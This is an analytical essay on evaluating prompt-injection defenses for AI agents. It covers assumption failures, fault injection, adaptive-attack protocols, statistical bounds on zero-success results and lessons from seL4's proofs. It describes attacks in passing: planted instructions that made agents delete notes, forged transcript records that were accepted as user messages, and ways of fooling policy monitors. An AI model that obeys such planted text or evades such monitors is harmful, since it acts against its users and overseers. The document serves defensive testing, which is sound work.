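Most products contain simpler deterministic controls, such as sandboxes, limits on network access, directories of vetted tools, and a rule that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't publicly indexed. Within their scope, these controls work whatever the model does. But none of them tracks how data moves, such as an account number going from a bill to a payment, so the theorems about information flow don't apply to products that have only these controls.

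Many companies that use agents haven't bought dedicated software against prompt injection. In VentureBeat's survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7% reported having it, and the rest said no or weren't sure. (A few people presumably skipped the question, since 100 answers can't produce 34.7%.) Much of this software consists of filters, which adaptive attacks have often beaten, so having it doesn't mean a company is well protected.

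### Combining the assumptions

Let F be the event that at least one assumption fails, and S the event that an attack succeeds. The overall risk then has an upper limit:

P(S) ≤ P(F) + P(S | every assumption holds)

At best, a paper's headline figure estimates the attack success rate when every assumption holds. Suppose a claim needs five independent assumptions, and each holds 95% of the time. All five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so P(F), the probability that at least one fails, is about 23%. If 1% of attacks succeed when all five hold, the upper bound on the overall attack success rate is about 24%. Reducing that 1% to 0.1% would lower the bound by less than 1 percentage point, but making one assumption certain would lower it by about 4.

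The real risk may be much smaller than the limit, because an attacker still has to find the failed assumption and have a reason to exploit it. The 95% figure is also only an illustration. In Yao and colleagues' survey of defaults, software enforced human approval for well under half of the pairs.

A single assumption can also have many parts, as with the 50 sources whose 2% error rates combine to give a 64% chance of at least one wrong label. If the labels on 50 tools were wrong as often as tool descriptions are (9.93%), that chance would be over 99%. This overstates the risk because the faulty descriptions are concentrated on a small share of servers. The servers in that study provided about nine tools each, so 50 tools might come from six servers. If each server's descriptions were all right or all wrong, the chance of an error would be about 47%.

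Averages mislead when an attacker can choose where to strike. If 49 of 50 tools have correct labels, the average accuracy is 98%, but an attacker who finds the mislabeled one can use it every time. An agent that read 100 random web pages a day would go about three years between encounters with the injections Khodayari and colleagues studied. An outsider who wants a company's money would instead put an injection in a bill the company is sure to read.

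Products differ just as much. Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete one note and planted an instruction to delete a second. Across five inexpensive models, the agents deleted both notes in 40% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 215 of 240 runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none, so an attacker would look for products that use GPT-4o-mini.

Failures are also rarely independent. A claim that needs five assumptions is more likely to hold if their failures overlap. If each assumption holds 95% of the time, the chance that all five hold is 75% when failures never overlap and 95% when they always do. Overlap weakens layered defenses, however, because all the layers are more likely to fail at once.

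Four safeguards failed at Cline: the sorting job's limited permissions, the handling of Khan's report, the replacement of the token and the check on that replacement. These failures were connected, whereas four independent safeguards with a 5% chance of failing each would all fail together about once in 160,000 cases. The shared cache made the limited permissions almost irrelevant, and the unanswered report left the credentials exposed for weeks. The page that staff used to check their work didn't list the token they had missed, so they couldn't catch the mistake.

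## How a conditional claim can be stated and tested

A company that installs an agent defense needs to know which of the defense's assumptions it must keep true, and how much protection it loses if one fails. The company can't work out either from an attack success rate alone.

### The parts of a usable claim

A developer can make a claim usable by stating five things:

- *Property.* What the defense prevents, in terms someone can check, such as "no payment goes to an account outside the supplier register".
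- *Attacker.* Which text the attacker can write, what they know about the defense and how many attempts they get.
- *Trusted base.* Every component that must work correctly, including any language model.
- *Assumptions.* Each condition, with the person or component that must keep it true.
- *Failure.* What an attacker gains when an assumption is false, and whether anyone would notice.

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper about security proofs, sorts assumptions by who controls them. An operator can control the configuration, for example by labeling a new tool's output. Defenders don't control how capable the attacker is, or whether hardware and outside services work as specified. The paper also warns that a developer can make a proof succeed just by assuming a weaker attacker, which is a good reason to read the description of the attacker before the result.

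Progent's headline result is that attack success on AgentDojo falls from 39.9% to 1.0%. A fuller version would read:

*With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, and software approving every policy change, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded in 1.0% of cases, compared with 39.9% without Progent. The agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4%. The attacker could write text in tool results but did not adapt it to Progent. The claim covers tool calls, not false statements in the agent's answers. It depends on the monitor, the policy-writing model and the assumptions below.*

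| Assumption | Who must keep it true | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The policy for each request excludes the attacker's call | The model that writes the policies | The monitor permits the harmful call and nobody gets a warning |
| Planted text doesn't get the policy loosened | The model that updates the policy, or a person if the operator requires approval | The attacker gains a permission for the rest of the task |
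| Every consequential action goes through a monitored tool | The operator, each time someone adds a tool | The policy has no effect on the unmonitored route |
| The attack needs a permission that the user's task doesn't | Nobody, because it depends on what users ask for | The attack passes as part of the task, like a forged account number on a bill |

The developer could add the results of attacks aimed at the policy updater. The longer version is less impressive, but an operator can act on it. For example, whoever installs tools is responsible for the third row.

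A claim should also say which version of the system it describes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do this for a defense that checks each tool call just before it runs. They prove guarantees for a strict configuration, in which the final call must pass a check on the origin of its data and another on whether the user authorized its effects. All their experiments use a looser configuration, which can restore a call that the origin check blocked, or repair a call without checking it again. The guarantees therefore don't cover the configuration they tested, and the experiments don't show how much work an agent could do under the strict one. Because the paper states this difference, a buyer can ask for a test of the strict configuration.

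### How seL4 publishes its assumptions

Specialists in formal verification, who prove properties of software with machine-checked logic, have published lists of their assumptions for years. One of the best-known systems they have verified is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). The proof shows that seL4's C code does what a precise specification requires. The abstract of *seL4*, a paper reporting the proof, states that it assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The researchers have since removed the compiler from this list on some processors by verifying the compiled program directly.

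The project keeps the current list on a web page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Several items have close counterparts in agent defenses.

| seL4 assumption | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly (on ARM processors) are correct | The code that carries labels from one value to the next is correct |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code set the kernel up properly | The first labels and rules are right |
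| No device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly | No tool acts without going through the monitor |
| For secrecy only, the hardware model includes every channel that could leak information | Timing, errors and harmless-looking requests reveal nothing |

The seL4 project acknowledges that the last assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so the secrecy proof covers only the channels in the model. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel generally can't prevent direct memory access, so whoever builds a system on seL4 has to check the devices and their drivers. The project also lists the platforms and configurations for which each property holds.

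Such a list saves reviewers work. Murray and van Oorschot quote one of the seL4 kernel's verifiers, who said in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", leaving reviewers to examine the rest. But the list can be incomplete. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that seL4 prevents unwanted information flows between separate partitions. Within a month after the team wrote up the proof's limits, Anna Lyons found that the kernel did not clear one piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so two isolated programs could have signaled to each other. The proof was sound, but its model of the hardware didn't include that state.

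Readers also overlook the conditions attached to a claim. In 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why the proofs do not guarantee this. Even an expert, Benjamin Pierce, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

The assumptions behind an agent defense need more upkeep than those behind a kernel, because a processor's design is fixed once it is built, while an agent's labels and tools can change whenever an employee connects a new service. A published list of assumptions for an agent defense should therefore include the events that require a new check.

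### Games with a rule that software can check

The security game that Villa and colleagues define for agents credits the attacker only with failures beyond those the agent makes on its own. A companion game, with no attacker, measures the agent's own failures. If a developer reports both results, readers can see when an agent with a low attack figure is still unreliable on its own.

The security game also lets the attacker choose the user's request. That makes the test harder than necessary for prompt injection, since the outsider in the bill example controls only part of what the agent reads. A test laboratory could fix the request and let the attacker write only the planted text. To score the results, it would also need a rule that software can check, such as "the account is in the supplier register".

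Villa and colleagues prove that a developer can split the work between a component that proposes a result and a filter that accepts or rejects it. If each satisfies its own part of the requirement under attack, the combination satisfies both parts. For the bill, a model could propose the payment and ordinary code could check the payee, so someone could test a separate claim about each. The filter can still be hard to build. Villa and colleagues expect a filter for a vague requirement to be about as complex as the model it checks.

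### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is still worth when one assumption in a long list is false, and whether anyone can even begin to measure it. For an agent defense, *fault injection* offers a way to do so. A tester makes one assumption false at a controlled rate and measures the damage:

1. Choose an assumption, such as correct labels, and keep the others true.
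2. Add code that corrupts a share r of the items. It might change "untrusted" to "trusted", forge a sender's name or remove a condition from a payment rule.
3. Run the same tasks and attacks at several values of r, with several random draws at each.
4. Plot attack success and utility against r.

Testers can borrow some techniques from research on ordinary agent failures. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes interceptors placed between an agent and its tools, model calls and safety checks. They record each injected fault in a file that the system under test can't see. *CatchBench* (2026) requires each fault to match a documented failure and the altered runs to resemble normal ones. Both of its fault types failed one of its criteria on its own data, so realistic faults are evidently hard to make. For faults in labels, a tester could start with those that have already happened, such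 as the bug that dropped labels in CaMeL.

Random faults simulate accidental errors. An attacker who can influence the labels, or who knows where the errors are, will use the most damaging ones, so a tester should also choose faults deliberately. How much the two kinds of fault differ in effect depends on how the defense fails.

Suppose an agent uses 50 outside sources. Five busy sources each supply 10% of its tasks, and the other 45 share the remaining half equally. If the defense fails gradually, a wrongly trusted source exposes only its own tasks. If the defense fails all at once, a single wrongly trusted source exposes every task, because it can write to a memory that they all read. Assume that attacks on exposed tasks always work. Random faults hit each label independently, while an attacker chooses which labels to hit, up to the average number that random faults would hit.

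| Labels corrupted | Gradual failure, random faults | Gradual failure, chosen faults | Failure at once, random faults | Failure at once, chosen faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 56% | over 99% | 100% |

For the gradual defense, random faults produce a straight line, while chosen faults produce a curve that rises steeply and then flattens once the attacker has used the busy sources. For the defense that fails at once, chosen faults produce a jump at the first error. With random faults, every attack on that defense succeeds in 64% of the draws and none succeeds in the other 36%. The average success rate of 64% doesn't show this split, so the tester should plot individual draws as well.

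A third kind of defense requires two independent errors before an attack can succeed. If each error occurs at random with probability r, the attack succeeds with probability r², or 1% when r is 10%. An attacker who can choose both errors removes most of this protection.

Marking trusted data as untrusted blocks legitimate work, so utility falls and users complain. The opposite error removes refusals, so utility may rise while the agent becomes less safe. ROPE illustrates this tradeoff, since loosening its rules nearly doubled utility but let almost a third of attacks succeed.

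A tester with little time can break an assumption once and observe the result. Li, Huang and colleagues put a forged record into the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed. This shows that the products accept forged records in their transcripts, but not how often an outsider could alter a transcript.

### The June 2026 protocol for adaptive tests

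Fault injection shows what happens when an assumption fails, but an attacker may also find a way to make it fail. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a protocol for testing out-of-band defenses against attackers who know the policy.

| Part | What the protocol specifies |
|---|---|
| Targets | Defenses that outsiders can run, such as Progent and CaMeL, on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, ASB |
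| Attacks | Text optimized against the monitor; forged provenance; attempts to talk the user into approving an exception; side-channel probes |
| Metrics | Harmful actions; utility relative to an undefended agent; how often the agent asks for approval; extra computation |

Most of these attacks target an assumption about labels, users or complete checking, as well as the model's willingness to obey. The approval metric matters because a defense could stop every attack by asking the user about everything. If strong, optimized attacks still fail, that would be evidence that these defenses are better than filters. Narisetty and colleagues have tried only a small part of the protocol. They ran one handwritten attack on Progent, and it did not raise attack success. In that trial, Progent used about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent.

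The protocol doesn't set a budget for the attacker, so two laboratories could follow it and get very different results. *MobileProbe* (2026), a test framework for phone agents, fixes the number of live attempts per task. It also points out that agents take different routes through the same task, so one agent may never see text planted at a fixed place. A tester should report such runs separately from failed attacks.

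### What a zero can support

An attack success rate of zero can also come from broken test software. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 planted texts never reached the agent but still counted as attacks. The software also overcounted successes, because it recorded one whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking the tool calls' arguments, attack success fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Shaw's replacement software won't start if the agent's task wouldn't lead it to the planted text or if the attacker's goal could never register as a success.

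If the zero is genuine, simple arithmetic shows what it supports. Let p be the true attack success rate and n the number of independent cases. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

AgentDojo's first version has 629 cases, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. But the cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, often with a single attack message. If an agent resists one attack during a task, it may well resist the others for the same reason.

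| What varies independently | Number | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 629 | 0.5% |
| User tasks | 97 | 3.0% |
| Attacker goals | 27 | 10.5% |
| Attack messages | 1 | 95% |

The truth may lie between the first two rows if results within a task are only partly alike. Let m be the average number of cases per task, here about 6.5, and ρ the correlation between results within a task. The effective number of cases is roughly

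n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 this is about 168, and the bound is 1.8%. ρ can't be estimated from a set of zeros, so a tester would have to estimate it from the undefended agent and hope that the defended one behaves similarly.

The last row applies when a paper generalizes to other wordings. Testing one message supports almost no conclusion about other wordings. Even the 0.5% bound assumes that future attacks resemble a random draw from the test set, whereas an attacker looks for exceptions. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of attack missing from the benchmark, such as those that build up over several sessions, for which Chu found no benchmark.

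Repeating the same test adds little evidence. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) audits its own campaign of 10,200 runs and finds only 180 distinct requests to the models, built from 15 distinct test situations. The models ran without random sampling, so repeated requests gave identical answers. If every run had been a failed attack, treating the runs as independent would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the attack success rate, while counting only the 15 situations as independent would have given 18%.

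Some papers average results within each task before calculating uncertainty, as *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) does for 24 AgentDojo tasks. Another common method is the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how much the average varies. It fails when there are no successes, because every resample is also all zeros and the interval runs from zero to zero. *Cortex* (2026) warns against reading such an interval as certainty. It also treats a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with one budget, so 320 queries against the same scenario don't count as 320 independent cases.

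### Attacks or proofs

Researchers disagree about how much a security claim is worth before anyone has seriously attacked the defense. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing against fixed or weak attacks doesn't provide convincing evidence of robustness. They say an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so its value depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. They also argue that a defense shouldn't count as computationally secure, as encryption does, if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in 24 hours.

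Supporters of formal guarantees value a proof even without such a test because it narrows what people have to defend. Murray and van Oorschot cite an earlier paper's argument that a guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on its assumptions. Once a label check is proved, for example, a reviewer can examine who assigns the labels instead of imagining new wordings of an attack.

For filters and trained models, Nasr and colleagues have the better argument, because nobody has proved how these models respond to arbitrary text, and these defenses have a poor record against adaptive attacks. For a small monitor made of ordinary code, a proof can cover attacks that no tester would have tried. But the proof is useful only if its remaining assumptions are easier to check than the original system. An operator can verify that "only these three tools can send money", but assuming that "the model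 writes the right policy for every request" brings back most of the uncertainty.

A defense with a proof still needs adaptive tests, but they should target the proof's assumptions. Rewording a message, even ten thousand times, would not defeat a sound label check, so a tester would learn more by looking for an unlabeled source, a forged field or a payment tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

### Costs, testers and checklists

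Strong tests require many runs. Bounding attack success at 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent cases with no successful attacks, roughly 30 times the number of tasks in AgentDojo. Injecting faults at five rates for each of three assumptions would take 9,435 runs on AgentDojo's 629 cases, before any repeats. A tester can start with deliberately chosen faults, since a single one may break the defense. If the defense survives, the tester can then measure how attack success changes with the rate of random faults.

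Nasr and colleagues advise academics who design a defense to spend time attacking it by hand and to make it easy for others to attack, because designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses themselves. They want companies to give human testers full details of every defense in use. Designers still have an interest in a good result, and outsiders may have an interest too, since two of the Progent reruns came from companies with their own products or systems in the same area.

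Only the operator, not an outside laboratory, can check whether a particular company labels its files correctly or has installed an unmonitored tool. Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification labs have any incentive to do this work. A buyer could create an incentive by requiring in the contract that a named person recheck the assumptions after each relevant change.

A standard list of faults would make results easier to compare, but designers could then tailor their defenses to it. A defense might tolerate the listed label errors and still fail when someone forges a sender's name. Some researchers on image classifiers made a similar mistake by treating a list of warning signs as a pass-or-fail test, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their own automated attacks shouldn't become a target for defenses. To limit this problem, testers can choose some of the faults and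 attacks after the designers have frozen the system. They can publish those tests afterwards so that others can check the result, and write new ones for the next defense.
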